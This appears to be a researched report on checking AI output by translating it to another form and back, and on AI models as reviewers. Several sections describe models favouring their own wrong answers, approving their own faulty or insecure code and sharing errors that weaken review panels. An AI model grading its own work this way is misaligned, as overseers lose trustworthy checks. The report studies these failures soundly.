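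GPT-4 repaired 97 of 164 functions with planted bugs when it translated the code into English and back, counting a function as repaired if any of several attempts succeeded. It did much worse on bugs from real projects. Its code passed all the tests for 17 of 130 bugs in one collection and 7 of 89 in another. When smaller models translated the Java code into another programming language and back, they repaired at most five of the 164 planted bugs on average. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues suggest that these translations were too literal and kept the bugs.

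One of the functions was supposed to find the largest prime factor of a number, but it lacked the check that a prime divides the number. StarCoderBase described it as returning "the largest prime factor of the number passed in". This description gives the function's purpose, which could have come from the name `largest_prime_factor`, but not what the code does. Two of the programs generated from such descriptions were correct.

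Names in the code can also lead a round trip to introduce errors. A function called `correct_parenthesis` dealt only with round brackets, but after one round trip the new code checked several kinds of bracket. Most of the new versions that failed passed fewer than a tenth of their tests, so the round trips damaged many programs as well as repairing some.

The repair rate after a single attempt is more useful for judging a routine check. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, had eight models summarise faulty Python functions and then rewrite them from the summary. When the request for a summary was neutral, the rewrites repaired 26–45% of the planted bugs. When the request mentioned that the code contained a bug, the rate rose to 52–65%, but a reviewer of an unchecked output would not know whether it contained a bug.

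No method repaired more than 11% of the incorrect functions that the models had written themselves. Twist and Zhang suggest that these failures reflect a deeper misunderstanding of the task. Unlike a bug planted in an otherwise correct program, a model's own mistake may be typical of the code it generates.

If converting code to a description and back repairs a bug, the repair helps only if people use the returned program. If the reviewer tests or reads only that program and then approves the original, the bug goes into use undetected. Running both programs on the same inputs avoids this, because their outputs differ where the bug was repaired. The difference doesn't show which program is wrong, but someone who knows what the code is meant to do can look at the input and choose the right result.

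### How the repair rate affects a check

A made-up example shows how much silent repair can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and a reviewer judges each program by comparing only its returned version with the request. The round trip silently repairs 30 of the wrong programs, so their returned versions match the request. Of the other 70, 90% show a mismatch, so the reviewer catches 63 errors. The round trip also introduces mismatches into 10% of the 900 correct programs, causing 90 false alarms. Only 63 of the 153 flags, or 41%, point to real errors.

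For a repair rate $r$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{90(1-r)}{90(1-r)+90} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

Suppose instead that software compares the returned version with the original. It then catches every error that the round trip repairs, provided the chosen inputs reveal the difference. An unrepaired error usually remains in the returned version and goes unnoticed. If the round trip also damages 10% of the programs with unrepaired errors, the software catches $100r + 10(1-r)$ errors, again with 90 false alarms.

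| Errors silently repaired | Returned version judged against the request: errors caught | Flags that are right | Returned version compared with the original: errors caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 81 | 47% | 19 | 17% |
| 30% | 63 | 41% | 37 | 29% |
| 60% | 36 | 29% | 64 | 42% |
| 90% | 9 | 9% | 91 | 50% |

Software that compares the original program with the returned one can detect an error only if the translation fails to preserve it. If the translation repairs no errors, the comparison is no better than flagging programs at random, which would be right 10% of the time because 10% of all the programs are wrong. A reviewer who judges the returned versions against the request misses every error that the translation repairs.

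The 30% row is within Twist and Zhang's range for planted bugs, and the 60% row is close to GPT-4's result after several attempts. But a model that checks its own work is probably closer to the 10% row. In that row, a fully automatic comparison would catch 19 errors and raise 90 false alarms, while the reviewer who knows the request would catch 81.

Both methods also depend on how often correct programs come back unchanged after being turned into a description and back into code. If 60% of the 900 correct programs came back changed, as happened with DeepSeekCoder's short descriptions, there would be 540 false alarms. With a repair rate of 30%, the reviewer would still catch 63 errors, but only about one in ten flagged programs would contain an error.

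## Mathematics and rules translated into a formal language and back

Mathematics allows a stricter check than running tests. Once a theorem and its proof are in a formal language, a program called a *proof checker* can test every step. Many mathematicians now use Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs. No matter how long a proof is or how convincing it sounds, Lean's core, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms or from results the kernel has already accepted.

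On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. There was no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of formal mathematics.)

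They had established that the code compiles, that the proof is valid, that it proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Only the last point needed human judgement, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines. Before the proof existed, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory vetted it.

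A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, and Lean has had such a bug, so several independently written checkers also examined the Riemann proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran one of them on all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on, and it found no errors.

No change of form for prose or ordinary code brings a gain like this. Translation into a formal language also makes one kind of silent repair harmless. If a translator fixes a gap in a written proof while putting it into Lean, the theorem is still true, which is all most readers want to know. But a change to the theorem's statement is never harmless, because the checker then certifies a different theorem.

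### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this faulty version:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The line looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake.

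A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Here is a made-up version that excludes zero but has another fault:

```lean
∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's theorem covers every exponent from 3 upwards, whereas this version requires only that *some* exponent works (∃ means "there exists"). The weaker version takes two lines to prove. If $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, then $c$ is larger than both $a$ and $b$, so $c^4 = c \cdot a^3 + c \cdot b^3$ is larger than $a^4 + b^4$. So the exponent 4 works whenever 3 does not. Lean would accept the proof, and its author could truthfully say Lean had checked it.

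A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the files for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that these files did, but a reader who saw a Lean file next to a paper might assume so.

Some statements are hard to check because they depend on many definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in Lean. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its theorem says, and Xena knew of no person who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. This is good evidence that they do not leave a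 group off the list, since the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence that they do not include groups that do not belong, because definitions that are too broad would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Wrong formulas in two logic datasets

Researchers also translate everyday sentences into *first-order logic*, a notation for statements with "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". "All monitors in the lab are discounted" becomes

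$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{LabMonitor}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Discounted}(x)).$$

Researchers train and test translation systems on FOLIO and MALLS, two standard collections of such pairs. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check part of each collection. Each reviewer judged half of the pairs being checked and then cross-checked the other half.

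The reviewers found that 117 of 275 formulas from FOLIO (42.5%) and 42 of 100 from MALLS (42%) were wrong. Software that checks grammar could have found only 29 of the errors in FOLIO and three of those in MALLS. The others were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, for example because they left out information or applied "all" to the wrong part of the sentence. The reviewers found no errors among 213 formulas from a third collection, which instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

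Some of the 42% is a matter of interpretation, since the reviewers considered the original sentence ambiguous for 19 of the 42 wrong formulas in MALLS. But the MALLS examples came from a set that its creators had described as human-checked, so people apparently approved many wrong formulas while looking at each one alongside its sentence.

Because of these errors, researchers who used the datasets to grade AI models marked some correct answers as wrong. After Brunello and colleagues corrected the formulas, the measured accuracy of one model, Gemma 4, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO.

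Using language models to choose which formulas people should review brought the FOLIO sample to 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of it. They would have had to review more than 76% of the sample to reach the same accuracy in random order. Part of this reduction in reviewing must come from the models' own corrections, because 42.5% of the formulas were wrong and repairing a fifth of the sample could not have raised accuracy above 77.5%.

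### Steps that pass the solver

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) checked the translation of reasoning steps that people had written for FOLIO's problems. OpenAI's o3-mini translated each step into logic. Z3, a *solver*, then tested whether the step followed from the premises its writer had cited. A solver looks for a situation that makes a set of formulas true, or proves that there is none.

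Ansari and Liza told the translator not to repair mistakes and to leave out any step that the available vocabulary could not express. As a result, 143 of 1,514 steps had no usable translation.

Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 1,075 passed. Ansari and Liza compared a random 50 of these with their translations and judged 46 faithful (92%). Three of the other four translations were stronger than the original, for instance because they rendered "or" as "one or the other but not both". These did not cause a wrong pass by themselves, since premises that support the stronger claim also support the weaker one. The fourth changed the meaning and could have let a bad step pass.

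The rate looks much better than the datasets' rate, but the sample was easier. It included only steps that had passed, from problems whose existing formulas supported the expected answer. Of the 763 problems with readable formulas, 354 had formulas that did not support it.

Failed steps were a less reliable guide to errors. Of the 230 that failed, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, and the writer had only cited too few or the wrong ones. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and attributed 21 to the human reasoning and the other 18 to faulty formulas, 11 from the translation and seven from the dataset.

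### How far compiling overstates faithfulness

A statement in Lean compiles if it obeys the language's grammar and combines objects of the right types. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translated statements compile but differ in meaning from the originals. Eight AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks, but not their proofs. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a random sample of 59 statements translated by another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times.

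| System | Compiled but rejected (% of statements) | Of these, real translation errors (% of statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Herald | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 29.5 | 23.8 |

People judged which of the agent's rejected translations were actually wrong. Two newer AI models did this for the other systems, and the models missed about one error in six on examples that people had already labelled.

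A translator can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, but it produced an accepted translation for only 27.3% of the statements, because most of its attempts did not compile. The agent had the widest gap but also the most accepted translations, at 57.7%, and 87.2% of its attempts compiled.

The agent could send a draft to Lean, read the error message and try again. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this tool alone, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, and statements that compiled but failed the test rose from nine to 76. Lean's error messages helped the model write valid code, but Lean could not check whether the code still stated the textbook's theorem.

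One of the agent's errors shows how hard such a mistake is to see. According to the textbook, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent translated this statement phrase by phrase. But some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib defines their inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the formal conditions but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

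Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this test, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements. The AI review found only four wrong translations among the 54 that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded the two models' translations differently although Lean proved them equivalent.

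Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors have become so rare that false alarms outnumber them, as in checking typed data. If a judge catches 90% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the compiling statements are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. A judge that was useful for weak translators can therefore raise mostly false alarms about strong ones. However, nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so those models' true error rate is unknown.

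### Texas law in a three-stage round trip

Laws have no equivalent of Mathlib's vetted formal statements. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) therefore used a round trip to check formal versions of 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. A language model translated each rule into a logical formula, translated the formula back into words, and then translated those words into a second formula. The three steps were separate requests with no shared conversation history, but all used the same list of permitted terms.

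Z3 then searched for a case where one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, the system uses a model to identify which stage first changed the meaning, based on the rule, the two formulas and the wording between them. The system then repairs that stage, repeats the later ones and compares the formulas again, for up to three rounds. Amrollahi and colleagues compared this method with restarting the whole process after each mismatch. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

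| Rules and translating model | No repair | Starting over | Repair, same model diagnoses | Repair, Claude diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 65% | 85% | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 82% | 86% | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 86% | 79% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first stage in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. This seems to be mostly due to its instructions, which were to examine the stages in order and stop at the first fault. It chose the first stage far less often when instructed to consider all three together.

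These percentages measure agreement, which can rise without the formula getting better. The first formula is the one people would use, but in about three quarters of its diagnoses for traffic rules, Claude blamed a later stage, and the repair left the first formula unchanged. Such a repair removed a false alarm if the diagnosis was right, but could hide an error if it was wrong.

One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's first formulas with the rules, without seeing Z3's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had a minor fault. A pass was therefore a fairly good sign that a formula was faithful, but most of the failures were false alarms. The researcher also judged which stage had gone wrong in each of the 11 failures and agreed with the system on seven.

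Amrollahi and colleagues also had a small language model compare each original rule with the version translated back into words. Rules that failed the equivalence test had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. This is weaker support for the test than it seems, because a bad translation back into words can cause both the change in meaning and the failure, even when the first formula is right.

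Like the round trips for code, the test misses any error that carries over into the second formula. Suppose a simplified rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless the road is divided, and the first formula leaves out the exception. The second formula will probably leave it out too, and Z3 will correctly report that the two are equivalent.

Every kind of repair failed on twenty-six rules. In some, the two formulas grouped "and" and "or" differently, as in the Ohio and Texas query. In others, the second stage turned an exception into a positive rule, and the last stage then gave it the opposite meaning.

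### Students' proofs and the missing transpose

A teacher marking a proof assesses the argument as well as the theorem, so a translator must not repair the argument. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' linear algebra proofs, written in ordinary mathematical language. A language model translates each step into Lean, and the system tries to prove it. A separate model request then translates the Lean back into words. This request does not include the student's text, so the model cannot simply repeat it.

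Experts reviewed the 137 proofs that 23 students submitted in study sessions. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the translator had corrected a slip. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean does not accept such a product even as a statement, so the translator revised it until it compiled, despite an instruction to preserve mistakes. Ansari and Liza had given their translator a similar instruction, but it could also leave a step untranslated.

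The check was very reliable when the translation was faithful. LeanSide accepted only one of the other 95 incorrect steps, which it had misclassified as a repetition of something already known and so had not checked. It also rejected 4% of the correct steps. Because proofs averaged eight steps, it wrongly flagged an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

LeanSide located errors well because it marks the step that fails, but its explanations were less helpful. The experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages for single steps described what was wrong. Many of the others were about technical details far below the level at which the students were thinking.

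Students saw their own step next to the prose version of the Lean code and judged whether the two meant the same. Measured against the experts' judgments, they caught 83% of the unfaithful steps and raised false alarms on 13% of the faithful ones, though there were only 40 unfaithful steps. In 11 revisions, a student discovered a slip by comparing their step with the prose version, which had corrected it.

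The students had an unusual advantage, because they knew what they had meant and the researchers kept asking them questions. Without prompting, they looked mostly at the steps with error messages, and a few missed an unfaithful translation because LeanSide had marked the step green. But doubtful students became more confident after they had checked that each step matched what they meant, not as soon as the whole proof was marked green.

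Guo and colleagues also showed the students the Lean code, after a five-minute introduction to reading it. Twenty of the 23 said they found nothing they needed in the code that was not already in the prose. The other three found something useful in the comments inside the code. One learned that a step LeanSide had verified was true only because both sides of the equation were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. The twenty could not write a proof in Lean, so their answer is unsurprising. No group judged the translations from the code alone, so the study does not measure how many more errors the prose exposed than the code alone would have. The prose may add little for people who can read the code, since the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues gained nothing measurable from exact English comments.

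## Answers reworded before an AI model judges them

Developers also use AI models as reviewers, to grade tests, supply rewards in training and approve the actions of other AI systems. A model that compares two answers tends to favour its own, which does harm when its own answer is the worse one. This *self-preference* seems to arise partly because models can recognise their own writing even without a label. Rewording therefore has an extra purpose here, since changing a few words might make the review fairer by hiding who wrote which answer.

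### Two synonyms in an answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model picked an option and gave a short reason. It then acted as reviewer and chose between its own answer and another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and ignored verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

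The three larger models were the better reviewers overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was better in only 66%. Reviewers were also more likely to favour a wrong answer if they could identify it as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

Mahbub and Feng then used another model to replace two words in the reviewer's answer with synonyms. This made reviewers less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to prefer the competing model's right answer to their own wrong one. The table gives the results for four more reviewers.

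| Reviewer | Own wrong answers rejected, original wording | Own wrong answers rejected, two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are modest, and three of the four reviewers still accepted about two thirds of their own wrong answers. Self-recognition can't fully explain the gains, because Mistral-Small gained the most but had correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time even before the change.

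The synonyms could have worked by making the answers worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare the original and reworded versions of 500 answers, and they found no difference in quality. Models that had written neither answer also reacted much less to the same changes.

If rewording makes a reviewer accept fewer of its own wrong answers, it may also make it accept fewer of its right ones. Across all the pairs, six of nine reviewers became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. It rejected more of its own wrong answers, so it probably rejected more of its right ones too.

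### When both answers have the same style

When Mahbub and Feng had the reviewer paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers sounded like the reviewer, reviewers recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more strongly. The researchers had expected the opposite, because if style reveals the author, removing all differences of style should work even better than replacing two words with synonyms.

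Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a reviewer model without stylistic clues chooses the answer that matches its own. It picked option B when it answered the question, so it still rates the case for B as more convincing, however it is worded. A paraphrase cannot remove this kind of self-preference without changing what the answer claims.

Another test paired the other model's right option with a reason written by the reviewer, and the reviewer's wrong option with the other model's reason. The three larger models chose the right option more often, so familiar writing could outweigh their earlier opinion. The two smaller models became less accurate.

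The paraphrases may also have weakened the right answers, because a model that disagreed with an answer had to reword the argument for it. Mahbub and Feng's human raters confirmed only that the synonyms did not damage the answers.

Rewriting code in another style had more encouraging results. Two Llama models compared programs after another model rewrote the code without changing its output on the tests. The Llama models became better at rejecting their own faulty programs in eight of 12 pairings with other models and no worse in the other four. Some pairings probably involved a few dozen programs at most, so the exact gains are unreliable.

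### How much of the preference is for oneself

A reviewer that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the reviewer's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure of self-preference is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}),$$

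where $s$ is the probability that the reviewer votes for the wrong answer over the same better one.

They applied the correction to the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng had used. Llama-4-Scout voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 28.8%, so only the difference of 6.5 percentage points is self-preference. Two smaller reviewers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for their own.

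Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the correction, but the share varied by model. On a test of general knowledge, about a third remained for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, so the models people would most want as reviewers still had considerable bias.

The correction is not perfect either. GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior news summaries about 20 percentage points more often than for its own. The other models' summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, since Roytburg and colleagues could establish only that both were worse than a third summary.

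They do not report separate results for reworded answers, so their study does not show whether synonyms reduce the self-preference that remains. It does suggest another explanation for Mahbub and Feng's result, which is that a reviewer unsure of the answer may change its vote after any small change in wording. The models that had written neither answer may have been steadier because more of them knew the right option. Replacing two words in the *substitute* wrong answers would help test this. If votes shifted just as much, recognition would explain little of the result.

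### One's own mistake presented as someone else's

Another method keeps the wording the same but changes who appears to have written it. People may overlook errors in their own essays because they know the text too well, but models can fail to correct even an error that someone else planted.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the question was what 1 + 1 makes, for instance, either the user or the model appeared to have answered 3. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to give the right answer:

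$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the user's message}}.$$

The average blind spot for 14 openly available models was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 mistakes by a user would recover from only about 28 of the same mistakes in its own reply. The models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected there.

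Tsui traced the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training one model on 5,306 pieces of reasoning, many with corrections, reduced it by 76%. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot, so the effect on planted errors may be small in many current systems.

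The results for natural errors are much weaker. When Tsui showed models their own real errors and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. A planted error often contradicts what the model has learned, but a natural error may be part of what it has learned. In that case, changing the apparent author makes no difference.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models point out a mistake as well as whether they get the final answer right. They planted a wrong claim in a model's written reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, they used 30 problems where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted.

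| Model and task | Mistake pointed out in its own reasoning | Mistake pointed out with the best outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |

The improvement was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the new label mattered more than the reminder. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help either, and one such warning reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 17% to 3%.

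However, the new labels hardly changed the final answers, because models had often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the wrong step. An outside label is therefore most useful for locating errors. But Chen and colleagues had to know which claim was wrong before they could apply the label, and someone reviewing an unchecked output doesn't know that.

Neither study shows how often a new label makes models object to correct text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate both good and bad work. The models wrote repairs for real software, then rated how likely each repair was to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the repair appeared in the user's message. The researchers ran the software's tests to see which repairs worked.

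The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 when the model rated its repair in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the repair in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in one reply. Ratings rose mostly for faulty repairs, so the models became worse at telling good repairs from bad, rather than just rating all repairs higher. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw when they had just written it.

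Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. The average ratings for "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. Developers therefore have to move the work into a new conversation, which is easy. They could easily miss the problem in testing, because the AUROC was 0.99 in either position when the models rated another model's repairs.

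### Solving again, asking again and judging again

Moving an answer to a new conversation removes the signs that the model wrote it but doesn't change the model's beliefs. Consistency checks repeat part of the work and compare the results to find errors. People often confuse three of these checks, but only one of them changes the form of the output.

| Check | What changes | What disagreement reveals |
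|---|---|---|
| Solving again and voting | The model makes new attempts at the same question | The answer depends partly on chance |
| Asking in other words | The model answers a reworded question | The answer depends on how someone asks |
| Rewording the answer and judging it again | The reviewer sees the same claim in new words | The verdict depends on the wording |

Repeating a question, rewording it, and having the model review reworded answers are all tests for inconsistency, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in June 1920, a year too late, will answer "1920" ten times out of ten. It will give the same year if someone asks when Germany signed the peace treaty at Versailles, and as a reviewer it will accept the claim in any wording.

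In *self-consistency*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model solves a problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program picks the most common final answer. This helps when correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong attempts reach different ones, as often happens in arithmetic. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, used repeated answers to detect false statements, assuming that a model invents different details each time. SAC3, from the same year, added reworded questions and a second model, because a model can repeat the same falsehood.

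*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the error stays the same when a model tries again. Small models estimated quantities that have to be worked out roughly, and the errors of two attempts by the same model had correlations of 0.73–0.91 on four sets of questions. A formula that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use for panels of AI reviewers translates this into a number of independent opinions. With $n$ opinions and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, it is

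$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

By this measure, averaging 30 attempts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.1 to 1.35 independent estimates. The errors of different models had correlations of 0.37–0.60, so averaging one attempt from each of 15 models would be equivalent to averaging 1.6 to 2.4 independent estimates. The formula doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which can do better on problems where wrong answers differ from one another.

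Rewording a request can expose errors that repeating it misses. Chen and colleagues used five wordings to ask Qwen2.5-72B to check reasoning that contained 30 mistakes. The model pointed out between three and ten of them, depending on the wording. A developer who tried only one wording could easily misjudge the model.

A stricter variant asks about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 openly available models on pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which reveals an error even if nobody knows which claim is true. But the method misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

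Researchers counted how many false claims two models both accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. In 30–78% of these shared errors, depending on the dataset, both models also contradicted themselves. A check for such contradictions would have missed the other 22–70%. The check also works less well for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all their remaining errors are consistent.

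Rewording an answer and judging it again tests the reviewer as much as the answer. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing words with synonyms changed verdicts even though the answers still made the same claims. If two verdicts on the same claim differ, one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The second verdict is not necessarily better, since Zhu and colleagues found that AI reviewers were slightly worse at judging maths solutions that a model had restyled.

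### Errors that different models share

A second model may not share the first one's false belief about the treaty, but it helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

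Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that graded other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the errors of much newer reviewers overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three equally good reviewers with independent errors would have reached about 98%.

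Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that connects correlation to missed errors. If two reviewers are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With error rates of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, two reviewers would both be wrong in 4.8% of comparisons, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. In 1,000 comparisons, the first reviewer would make 80 errors, and the second would repeat 48 of them. Only the other 32 would show up as disagreements. The reviewers would also disagree on another 32 comparisons where only the second was wrong.

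Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels in the dataset. If a pair is mislabeled, all the reviewers that judge it correctly will seem to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker reviewers, which made many errors of their own. When reviewers have an error rate of only 8%, a few wrong labels could matter far more.

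Combining strong and weak reviewers made their errors more independent but did not always improve the verdict. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent reviewers, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the same 400 pairs, slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models. On 300 pairs about the safety of answers, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often than they were (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

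Other studies also find that models' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Errors overlap even more in forecasts of future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the average correlation across six models was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since every sensible forecaster looks wrong when something unlikely happens.

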